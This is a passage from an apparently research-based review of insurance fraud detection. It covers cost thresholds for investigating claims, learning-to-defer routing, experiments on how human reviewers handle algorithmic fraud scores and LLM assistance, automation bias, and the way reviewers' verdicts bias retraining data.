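Success rates differ too, at 69.52% and 62.10%. In this model, the policy that minimises cost finds fraud more often in some investigated groups than in others, so a bias check can't treat unequal success rates alone as proof that investigators are prejudiced. The policy could still be unfair to honest customers.

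Fraudsters may learn to hide red flags. Suppose a flag appears in 40% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones. If half of fraudsters can hide it, it still appears in 20% of fraudulent claims and remains useful. If three-quarters can hide it, it is equally common in both groups and no longer helps the insurer tell them apart. The authors show that the cut-off policy still works as long as the flags remain informative, though it catches less fraud for the same money.

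Insurers can also discourage false claims without investigating anyone. Muller, Schmeiser and Wagner (2021), in *Insurance Claims Fraud*, describe raising a policyholder's next premium after any claim, a common strategy in motor insurance. This costs the insurer very little, but it raises premiums for every honest claimant too.

### Pay, review or block

Many fraud systems use two thresholds. They approve cases with low scores, send the middle ones to a person and block the highest. For an insurer, approving means paying the claim or accepting the application, and blocking means refusing it.

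If more claims pass the break-even test than an insurer has time to review, it has to rank them, preferably by expected net benefit, p(qL + h) − (c + h), rather than by score alone. For example, an $8,000 claim with a 30% chance of fraud has an expected net benefit of $660, while a $2,000 claim with a 90% chance has one of $480, so the insurer should review the larger claim first despite its much lower score. If some reviews take far longer than others, the insurer should rank claims by expected net benefit per hour of review.

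The cut-off should also move with the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that can answer a question itself or pass it to an expert. Their rule is to pass on a question when the model's expected accuracy is below

1 − M(b) ÷ e

where e is the cost of a wrong answer and M(b) is the full cost of adding a case when b others are waiting, including the extra delay for later cases. If a wrong answer costs $1,000 and adding a case costs $100, the expert should get everything on which the model is less than 90% accurate. If a backlog raises the cost to $300, the figure falls to 70%. When the queue is full, nothing more goes to the expert.

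Taking account of the queue made a difference only when experts couldn't keep up. Saketos and colleagues tested the rule on mathematical and medical questions and assumed that experts are always right. Insurers also have less freedom to stop sending cases, because a claim that needs investigation must still be investigated when the SIU is busy. But waiting does increase h, the burden on an honest customer. If a backlog raises h from $200 to $500, the threshold for an $8,000 claim rises from 14% to 20%.

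### Which decisions to automate

The case for paying clear claims automatically is strong. With a 1% chance of fraud, reviewing an $8,000 claim would cost $400 and save $40 on average. Automatic payment also gets customers their money sooner and gives reviewers more time for difficult cases.

However, Deng (2026) points out in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that a good ranking isn't enough to show that automation is safe. A model might give the riskiest claims the highest scores and still let too much fraud through among low-scoring claims. Deng proposes automating a range of scores only if recent, randomly chosen audits show that the error rate is low enough, after allowing for changes since the audits.

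For example, an insurer might accept 1% fraud among the claims it pays automatically. If it audits about 300 of them at random and finds no fraud, it can be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. If the rate could have risen by half a percentage point since then, it needs about 600 clean audits to be 95% confident that the current rate is below 1%. Without some assumption about how fast the fraud rate changes, no number of old audits is enough, because the rate today could be anything.

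Deng simulated this on two sets of payment data and one of cryptocurrency transactions, assuming no change over time. The system automated 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases respectively, but people still reviewed 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1%. Each pair of figures adds up to more than 100% because people also audited some automated cases. In the cryptocurrency data, those audits were more than half of the review work.

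Automatic refusal is harder to justify, although a simple cost calculation can favour it. Suppose an insurer automatically refuses 1,000 claims of $8,000, each with a 97% chance of fraud. About 30 honest customers would lose a total of $240,000, while reviewing all the claims would cost $400,000. Even if reviewers caught every mistake, the review would be worthwhile only if a false accusation caused each of those customers more than about $5,300 of harm beyond the lost payment, and a fraud marker could easily cause that much.

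A high score doesn't prove fraud, so someone still has to find a towing bill or check photographs. Automatic blocking is more reasonable for payment cards because the customer can often confirm a purchase and try again within minutes. A sensible approach for insurers is to let software pay claims or hold them for review, but leave every refusal to a person.

If software can refuse claims, reviewers get the uncertain cases in the middle, but if a person must decide every refusal, they also get the highest-scoring cases. Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, took the second approach because they read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring human verification before any sanction. The article itself is less strict, since it allows exceptions. On three benchmark datasets, only one of them about fraud, they found that sending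 reviewers the cases most likely to be positive turned up more positives than choosing cases to improve the model.

### Learning to defer

The rules so far treat all reviewers as interchangeable. Learning-to-defer methods assign each case to the model or to a person, whichever is more likely to be right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with the simpler approach of sending people the cases on which the model is least confident. A person may be just as unsure about those cases, and might help more on cases where the model is fairly confident but often wrong.

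The original method trains a second model to make the assignments. It minimises the total, over all cases, of

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (reviewer's loss + γ)

where s is 1 if the case goes to a person and 0 otherwise, "loss" measures how wrong the decision is, and γ is a fixed charge for the person's time.

Leitão and colleagues list several obstacles to using this method in fraud detection. Training usually requires a human verdict on every past case, from each reviewer if there are several, but in their example of online purchases, analysts see only about 5% of cases. The method may also train the main model to ignore cases likely to be passed to a reviewer, so its score would be of little use to the reviewer who gets them. If several reviewers were then absent, the model would have to decide the cases it was worst at.

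Most versions also ignore how much work each person can do. Suppose that two reviewers each have time for one more case, and these are their chances of getting it right:

| | Staged collision | Altered invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90% | 85% |
| Reviewer B | 60% | 80% |

If the invoice arrives first and goes to the better reviewer, A, then B gets the collision, and together they make 1.45 correct decisions on average. Deciding both assignments together gives A the collision and B the invoice, which raises the average to 1.70. A method that always chose the best person for each case would give both cases to A.

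### Tests with simulated fraud analysts

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a public dataset for testing such methods with limits on each person's workload. It contains a million synthetic bank account applications, based on real ones, and the verdicts of 50 synthetic analysts. The researchers generated each verdict by taking the correct answer and sometimes reversing it, with a probability that depended on the application and, for many analysts, on the model's score. Some analysts mostly followed the model, some used little information, and some were especially likely to reject older applicants by mistake.

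The system declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to analysts up to their capacity, and accepted the rest. The table shows the range of results for the mixed team across 16 combinations of batch size, workload and absence; the full test had 300 scenarios. The fairness ratio is the lower of two age groups' wrongful rejection rates divided by the higher, so 1 would mean the rates were equal.

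| Who decides | Cost of errors | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 | 0.33 |
| Analysts chosen at random | 746–768 | 0.29–0.30 |
| Best available analyst, one case at a time | 773–790 | 0.31–0.34 |
| Best assignment for the whole batch | 765–789 | 0.32–0.37 |

Adding analysts cut the cost by 16–19% when the system chose them at random. Trying to match cases to analysts produced a smaller improvement, perhaps because the training data contained too few frauds for the system to learn each analyst's weaknesses. Matching cases across the whole batch generally did better than random assignment when all the analysts were of one simpler type, such as those who mostly followed the model.

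The cost measure counts one missed fraud as equal to about 19 wrongly rejected applicants. The researchers derived that ratio from a target for the model's false positive rate, so it isn't an estimate of the harm to customers. A manager who used only this measure would have chosen a team of only analysts biased against older applicants over a team of standard analysts, because the biased team scored better.

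*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called DeCCaF. For each past case, it needs a verdict from only one analyst. One model is trained to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right, and a solver then assigns a whole batch of cases within each analyst's workload limit.

In tests with teams of nine synthetic analysts, across six scenarios with 25 variations of each, DeCCaF reportedly reduced costs by an average of 8.4%. In one typical scenario, errors cost 4.0 per 100 alerts with random assignment, 3.63 with a rival deferral method and 3.4 with DeCCaF. DeCCaF was significantly better than the rival in five of the six scenarios. In the other, where wrongful rejections counted for very little and there were fewer alerts, it did no better than random assignment.

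The low weight on honest applicants also affects these results. In the same typical scenario, the simulated analysts wrongly rejected about 2.7 honest applicants for every fraudster they stopped. An insurer using a realistic value for h might prefer a different assignment or different analysts.

Good routing can also make a skilled reviewer look worse. If the system sends one person the hardest cases, that person's error rate may rise above everyone else's. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving each reviewer randomly chosen cases so that their error rates can be compared fairly.

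Both studies simulate fraud in bank-account applications and date from before 2025. They are closest to underwriting alerts, where someone also accepts or rejects an application. Claims are less similar because the verdict depends on evidence that an investigator has to find. The simulations also include the correct answer for every case, which an insurer would rarely have.

### Work since 2025

Later research addresses some of the practical obstacles, mostly outside fraud. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) presents a way to choose among experts without training a separate deferral model. In image tests, the method still sent 49–64% of cases to people, far more than a claims department could handle. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses limited budgets for consulting experts, using ten standard datasets.

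Fatigue probably matters more for claims handlers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets each expert's accuracy change during a shift. The simulated experts are most accurate after 2.5–10% of their workload and later get worse. A system like this might send a difficult claim to a slightly less skilled handler who has just started work. The tests used image datasets, so an insurer would have to measure how its own handlers' accuracy changes over a day.

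Staff changes are another problem. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers teams whose members and skills vary. In one image test, its method chose suitable experts more often than random selection did. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) also covers experts who change over time.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives an illustrative fraud example in which a bank can pay for an account's recent transactions or for a report on the customer's device. The system chooses both which expert should decide and what information to buy. The experts are models, but a claims department faces a similar choice. For a suspected staged collision, paying an engineer to inspect the car might be more useful than sending the same file to a more experienced handler.

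## Experiments on people who review flags

To measure how often reviewers catch a system's errors, researchers have to give real people cases with known answers or wait for a system to go wrong by accident, because simulated analysts make mistakes at whatever rate the researcher sets. The experiments closest to insurance used professional payment-fraud analysts. Others come from child protection, hiring, lending and debt cases, where people also decide what to do with a computer's suggestion.

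### Fraud analysts, scores and explanations

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested three professional fraud analysts on 1,300 past purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model handled clear cases automatically, so the analysts saw only purchases with middling fraud scores. Half of the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the fraud score, and finally an explanation listing the six inputs that contributed most to the score. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a similar method for models built from decision trees.

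| What analysts saw | Cases | Correct | Frauds caught | Honest purchases blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

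The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to barely above chance. The drop is significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08), and with 200 cases, each accuracy figure has a 90% margin of error of roughly six percentage points. Explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy, but none of the improvements over the score alone was statistically significant.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment with the same three analysts a year later. The researchers thought the earlier set-up was too far from the analysts' real work. About 15% of the purchases that analysts review in practice are fraudulent, compared with 50% in the 2021 test. People who expect mostly honest customers will approve too many purchases in a half-fraudulent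 sample, and the analysts in that test approved more than three-quarters of the purchases when they could see the score.

Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the 15% rate, used 500 purchases for each condition, and let analysts escalate a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they normally can. They also added two placebo explanations, one listing inputs picked at random and the other listing irrelevant inputs, such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp.

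The study mainly measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose. It assumed that missing a $100 fraud costs the retailer $300, counting fees and the fraud it might attract later, while blocking an honest $100 purchase costs $80. An insurer couldn't use this measure directly, because wrongly refusing a claim can save the insurer money, and most of the loss falls on the customer.

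| What analysts saw | Correct | Frauds caught | Honest purchases blocked | Escalated | Average time | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
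| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| Random explanation | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| Irrelevant explanation | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

This time the score improved accuracy, mostly because analysts blocked fewer honest customers. It didn't help them catch more fraud, and the change in lost revenue was too small to distinguish from chance. Analysts may have been faster largely because they were more confident and escalated fewer cases. If the average times include the ten minutes that the researchers added for each escalation, the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

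The real explanations slowed analysts down without improving their decisions, and placebo explanations did about as well. Analysts nevertheless felt better informed, and were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone. If an insurer asks its handlers whether they like the reason codes, they could easily be enthusiastic even if the codes don't help.

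Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when fraud is uncommon. An analyst who approved every purchase in this experiment would have caught no fraud but still been right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition.

Amarasinghe and colleagues wrote that the 2021 study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but the 2021 paper reported no significant gain over the score alone. The two experiments' results therefore differ less on explanations than the later paper suggests. They differ more on the score, which lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other.

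Neither experiment is conclusive. Both ran the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results, and three analysts are too few to represent the profession. The later test had only about 75 frauds per condition, so the analysts could have caught noticeably more or fewer with explanations without the difference being statistically significant. The purchases also date from 2019. Still, these studies don't provide enough evidence to claim that SHAP values help fraud reviewers.

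### When the score is wrong

Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what happened when a technical fault fed the model wrong values, often zeros, so that some of the scores staff saw were too low and others too high. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with decisions on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

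Staff often made up for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Their judgement seems to have been good, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Allegheny's staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. In most bands, they investigated these families about as often as families whose score was correct. The only clear difference was in the top band, where the tool marked some calls for mandatory investigation and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline. Staff investigated 66% of all the calls with this mark and 57% of those that should not have had it. In insurance, a score that is too high is the error that sends an honest customer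 to the SIU.

The staff didn't have to notice the fault to correct for it. They had heard the call and could open the original records, and some had learned the job before the tool existed. In the same way, a claims handler can clear a "new policy" flag without knowing that the database holds the wrong date, but only if they open the policy document and see that it is from 2023. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that their study is retrospective, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered most.

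The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers correct discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times. One group decided without AI support, a second saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

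Participants followed the fair and generic systems equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and became a bias against women with the generic one. The generic system also produced discrimination against Italians, while the fair one didn't remove bias by nationality.

Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a system's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants departed from the advice partly to suit their own preferences, but the discriminatory grades still influenced them.

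The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) suggests in its summary of the experiment that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. The results more clearly support the weaker claim that the reviewers failed to remove it. Because the reviewers followed the biased system only loosely, they probably diluted its bias a little. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring software, note that few studies have compared the fairness of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

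### Reviewers helped by language models

Language models can read a whole file and point the reviewer to the relevant page. The best recent test of this is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), set in the Superior Court of Los Angeles. The court handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, where the person sued usually hasn't replied. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case and check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them a defect should have prevented judgment entirely, and in 10% the amount should have been lower.

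The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1, which was already dated when the paper appeared. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", gives a reason, and links to the quotations or tables that support it. Software first confirms that each quotation appears in the file.

In a randomized experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant after 80 minutes of training. Each student had twelve cases and up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant were more accurate, by about 5.3 percentage points, and spent 26% less time on each requirement. The gains were largest where a reviewer had to search many pages for a fact. Accuracy rose from 86% to 95% on the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt, but only from 90% to 91% on whether the request matched the original complaint.

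| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount written off | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On most requirements, the students and the assistant together did slightly better than either alone, but the researchers couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the small advantage over the assistant. In the last row, the students would have done better on average by accepting every recommendation.

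An insurer could use a similar tool to find a towing bill or compare dates across a claim file. The result may not carry over to deciding whether a claim is fraudulent, because the documents in the experiment contained an answer for every legal requirement, while a dishonest claim can have perfect paperwork. The students were also new to the work and had more time than the court's staff.

What the model writes seems to matter a great deal. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested language-model commentary on predictions of people's income and of whether offenders would reoffend. Two ways of presenting it made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed wrong predictions. The assistant in Los Angeles instead gave its users a quotation they could check against the file in a few seconds.

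Reports from fraud departments are more favourable, but they are much weaker evidence. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules (people who move criminal money through their own accounts) and writes a narrative for each alert. In its first month, with three full-time analysts, over 89% of alerts proved worthwhile, compared with 61% under the old rules, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. But the detection model changed when the narratives were introduced, and there was no comparison group. If the analysts who read the narratives also decided which alerts were worthwhile, persuasive narratives could have raised the percentage even if detection had not improved.

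In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six money-laundering investigators rated reports drafted by a language model. They gave the reports 70% for completeness and estimated the time saved at 61%. Both figures are opinions, and the experience of the fraud analysts who felt more confident with LIME is a good reason not to treat them as measurements.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can make a reviewer overlook something because the system didn't flag it (an omission) or act on a wrong flag despite evidence against it (a commission). Worledge and colleagues measured this bias in cases where an assistant's recommendation was wrong, comparing students who saw the recommendation with students who worked alone. Those who saw the advice caught most of the mistakes but accepted some in cases that unassisted students got right. These losses were smaller than the gains from correct advice.

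London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, according to a study cited in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021).

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a better grade made people more likely to choose an applicant, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and the other facts on the screen. This doesn't prove anchoring, since it can be sensible to give some weight to a system that predicts well. An experimenter could test for anchoring by showing different reviewers the same claim with randomly chosen scores and checking whether the average verdict moves with the score.

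Neither experiment with fraud analysts measured fatigue separately. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research on related but different factors, which found that time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on a system. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have less than a third of the 14 minutes a case that trained research assistants needed to apply the full guidelines. An insurer could measure fatigue fairly cheaply by placing comparable closed files at random points in a shift and checking whether verdicts get worse towards the end.

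Reviewers may also miss problems because they are rare. Of the 92 cases in the Los Angeles study, all chosen because someone had requested a default judgment, six had defects serious enough to prevent one, but the court rejected none of those six. The attorneys' limited time per case may explain this as well as rarity does. But students with more time also struggled with the rarest defect they faced, a break in the record of who had owned the debt, which occurred in 6 of 204 reviews. Working alone, students found three of the six and wrongly rejected about 22 sound cases. With the assistant, they still found three but wrongly rejected about 11.

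The fraud analysts' results suggest that people used to mostly honest cases approve too many when fraud becomes common, as happened in the sample where half the cases were fraudulent. If a new model suddenly raised the precision of an insurer's flags from 32% to 80%, experienced handlers might keep clearing flags at the old rate.

### Designing a better review

One proposal is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the score. The two fraud experiments give mixed support, because analysts without a score were more accurate than those with one in the first experiment and less accurate in the second. Neither experiment tested the full procedure, in which a reviewer records a provisional verdict, sees the score and then decides again.

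The more certain benefit of recording a provisional verdict before seeing the score is that the insurer can measure the score's influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when a person and a system agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or reached the same answer independently. A provisional verdict shows which happened. If a handler first writes "cleared", sees a score of 0.86 and changes it to "refer to SIU", the score changed the decision. Across several hundred cases with known answers, the insurer can count how often such changes were improvements.

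When handlers receive a flagged claim, they already know that software found it suspicious. An insurer could mix unflagged claims into the same queue so that handlers can't assume a claim was flagged. This takes extra time, so it probably makes more sense for a sample of claims than for all of them.

In blind second review, another reviewer examines the file without seeing the score or the first verdict. Worledge and colleagues set their correct answers in a similar way, by taking the majority view of three research assistants who had worked independently. Pairs of assistants agreed 92% of the time on the amount written off, but most cases met the requirement, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That value implies that chance alone would have given 84% agreement.

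Jesus and colleagues also had their analysts review some purchases in common. Average agreement was 77% with the data alone and 63% with the score, although they warn that the shared set was small. If claims handlers disagreed that much, a customer's treatment would depend heavily on who reviewed the claim. A second review would reveal such disagreements but might not correct a mistake that both reviewers made.

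An insurer can test its reviewers with planted cases, for which it already knows the right answers. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used this method with machine-learning researchers, who had an hour to find errors planted in a research paper. The experimenters first removed the most obvious errors, because catching those would show very little. An insurer could take a closed claim it knows was honest, give it an inflated score or a wrong start date, and see whether handlers clear it. If they upheld 10 of 50 such flags, the estimated error rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%.

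The planted files have to be closed claims, because putting wrong scores on live ones would harm real customers. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised trial of that kind in child welfare would be unethical. The test can cover only desk work, because a handler can't telephone the customer in an invented case. Planted fraud may also be easier to spot than real fraud. Even so, planting files is the most direct of the three checks on reviewers' accuracy, and an insurer could do it within a few weeks.

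Training and explanations don't seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. Green reports that it has persisted in studies where people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In interviews with the Joint Research Centre, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right, which claims handlers rarely get on the claims they pay.

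### The case against relying on reviewers

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt systems that nobody should use. He also argues that this promise shifts blame from the managers who chose a system to the front-line employees who agreed with its output.

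Much of his evidence comes from criminal courts. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants before trial, so detention rates stayed higher than they would have been if the judges had followed them. Judges also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The results got worse when judges used their real authority to override the algorithm.

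Allegheny County is the main counterexample, and Green mentions it himself. Its staff had information the model lacked, including the caller's own words and correct versions of records that a fault had corrupted. A judge predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date may have little information beyond what the algorithm uses, and nobody can know the answer yet. Fraud is a question about the past, so an investigator can find the photograph or bill that settles it. This gives human review of claims a better chance than Green's examples suggest, unless the reviewer sees only the score and the claim form the model processed.

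Green also argues that if a system needs many overrides, its owner should improve it or stop using it. This is convincing for a tool that recommends a final decision, but less so for a fraud flag, which may be worth raising even if it is usually wrong, as long as the first check is quick and harmless to the customer.

Green's warning about false security applies almost unchanged to insurers, particularly where supervisors accept human involvement as a reason for lighter controls. Before a government agency adopts a system, Green would require it to show evidence that its reviewers can oversee the system, and then to get public approval. A private insurer is unlikely to seek public approval for its fraud model, but it could test its handlers on planted cases before using it.

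### What an override rate can't show

Some regulators warn in their guidance that a decision should count as fully automated if people agree with the system too often. That treats disagreement as a sign of good review. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's 4,340 flags, of which 1,400 are correct, go to different teams. One of the teams below uses a better model, which also produces 4,340 flags, of which only 217 are wrong.

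| Team | Override rate | Frauds cleared by mistake | Honest customers still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers | 68% | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewers who clear 68% at random | 68% | 948 | 948 |
| Reviewers who clear 5% at random | 5% | 70 | 2,793 |
| Perfect reviewers with the better model | 5% | 0 | 0 |

A regulator who saw only the override rates couldn't tell the perfect reviewers from the random ones. The Joint Research Centre's participants departed from the system's advice very often, yet its bias still affected whom they chose. Good results can also mislead a regulator. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who simply comply with an accurate system will get good results without distinguishing its good advice from its bad.

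A more useful comparison is between the override rates on wrong and correct flags. A team that cleared flags at random would override both at the same rate. In Allegheny County, staff declined to investigate 43% of the calls that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory, against 34% of all calls with that mark. This suggests that they recognized some of the errors, but far from all of them. To make this comparison, an insurer would need to find out which flags were wrong, either by planting cases or by carefully rechecking a random sample.

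## Why reviewers' verdicts are biased training data

Once reviewers have judged thousands of flagged claims, the insurer can retrain the fraud model on their verdicts. Each verdict becomes a label (fraud or honest) for a past claim, and the model learns whatever distinguishes the claims labelled fraud from the rest. Those differences include real signs of fraud, but they also reflect which claims the old model flagged and the reviewers' own habits.

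### From 4,340 flags to 1,414 recorded frauds

The hypothetical insurer's model flags 1,400 of the 2,000 frauds, along with 2,940 honest claims. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the frauds they see and clear 90% of the honest claims, which is better than the professional analysts did in the payment-fraud experiments. The insurer records every unflagged claim as honest.

| | Labelled fraud | Flagged, then cleared | Never flagged, labelled honest |
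|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,120 | 280 | 600 |
| Honest | 294 | 2,646 | 95,060 |
| Total | 1,414 | 2,926 | 95,660 |

Of the 1,414 claims recorded as fraud, 294 (21%) came from honest customers. The training data also labels 880 real frauds as honest, because reviewers cleared 280 of them and never saw the other 600. Only 56% of the real frauds are labeled correctly.

The chance that a claim gets a fraud label is

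r = s × [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

where s is the chance that the system flags the claim, p is the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent, a is the share of frauds that reviewers recognise, and b is the share of honest cases they wrongly uphold. Here that gives 0.0434 × (0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.1), or about 1.4%. The retrained model estimates r for each kind of claim, so it becomes more suspicious of anything that attracts flags or harsh verdicts, even if it has nothing to do with fraud.

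Suppose half of the 2,000 frauds involve new policies and half are inflated repair bills on old ones. The old model flags all 1,000 new-policy frauds but only 400 of the inflated bills. Reviewers recognise 80% of the flagged frauds of each kind, which produces 800 fraud labels for new policies and 320 for repair bills. New-policy fraud is therefore two and a half times as common as repair-bill fraud in the data used to retrain the model. If the number of flags stays the same, more of them will go to new policies next year, and even fewer inflated bills will get a fraud label.

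Missing labels do less damage if every fraud is equally likely to be labelled. If that chance were always 56% and no honest claim were ever labelled fraud, every score would be 56% of its correct value, but the claims would stay in the right order. Even then, a claim with a 20% chance of fraud would score 11%, and the insurer might skip a worthwhile review. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers the harder problem, where the chance of a label depends on the case itself. In its example, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends partly on money and on how bad the symptoms are. In the insurance example, the chance of a label is 80% for new-policy fraud and 32% for inflated bills.

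Testing the new model on the same labels won't reveal the problem. A perfect model would flag all 2,000 frauds and nothing else, but only 1,120 of them are labelled as fraud, so its measured precision would be 56%. A model that copied the old system and its reviewers exactly would flag the 1,414 recorded frauds and score 100%, while wrongly flagging 294 honest people and missing 880 frauds. An insurer that relied on the test results would choose the copy. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

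### Claims that nobody investigated

Selective labels are labels that exist only for cases someone chose to investigate or otherwise act on. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person.

Leitão and colleagues point out that a retailer can discover payment fraud only if it approved the purchase. Insurers, by contrast, learn most about the claims they investigate and very little about the ones they pay. A correction designed for declined card payments therefore can't be reused unchanged for claims.

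An insurer can treat the uninvestigated claims as honest, as in the table, or leave them out. If it leaves them out, it trains the model on 4,340 claims, 33% of them labeled as fraud, and applies it to a population in which 2% of claims are fraudulent. *Selection bias and auditing policies for insurance claims* (Ayuso, Guillén and Pinquet, 2007) examined this mismatch using real insurance data in which adjusters had chosen the claims to audit. A model fitted only to the audited claims overestimated the risk of fraud among incoming claims. A joint model of the audit decision and fraud came fairly close to the results of random auditing, but it was somewhat unstable when the inputs changed.

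Handlers also act on information that isn't in the database. Suppose 100 customers report a theft without receipts, and a handler refers the ten who sounded evasive on the phone. Five turn out to be lying. A model trained on those ten cases, with data on the missing receipts but not the phone calls, would estimate a 50% chance of fraud for all such customers, including the 90 who sounded straightforward. Battaglini et al. (2024) describe the same risk in tax auditing, where researchers see outcomes only for the returns that officials selected, perhaps using information the researchers don't have.

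The usual statistical correction gives extra weight to kinds of cases that people rarely check. If handlers investigate one in ten windscreen claims, each investigated claim counts as ten. But if they never investigate windscreen claims, there are no verdicts to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the experts knew. They propose learning from decisions on which experts consistently agree, if there is reason to think the agreement reflects expertise, but agreement not to investigate windscreen claims could equally reflect a shared habit.

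### Mistaken verdicts

The effect of the 294 wrong fraud labels depends on which customers received them. If those customers resemble honest customers in general, the labels mostly add noise. If half of those customers paid cash for their belongings and have no receipts, the model can learn to treat missing receipts as a sign of fraud. It then flags more people without receipts, reviewers doubt them as before, and the next set of labels wrongly marks even more of them as fraudulent.

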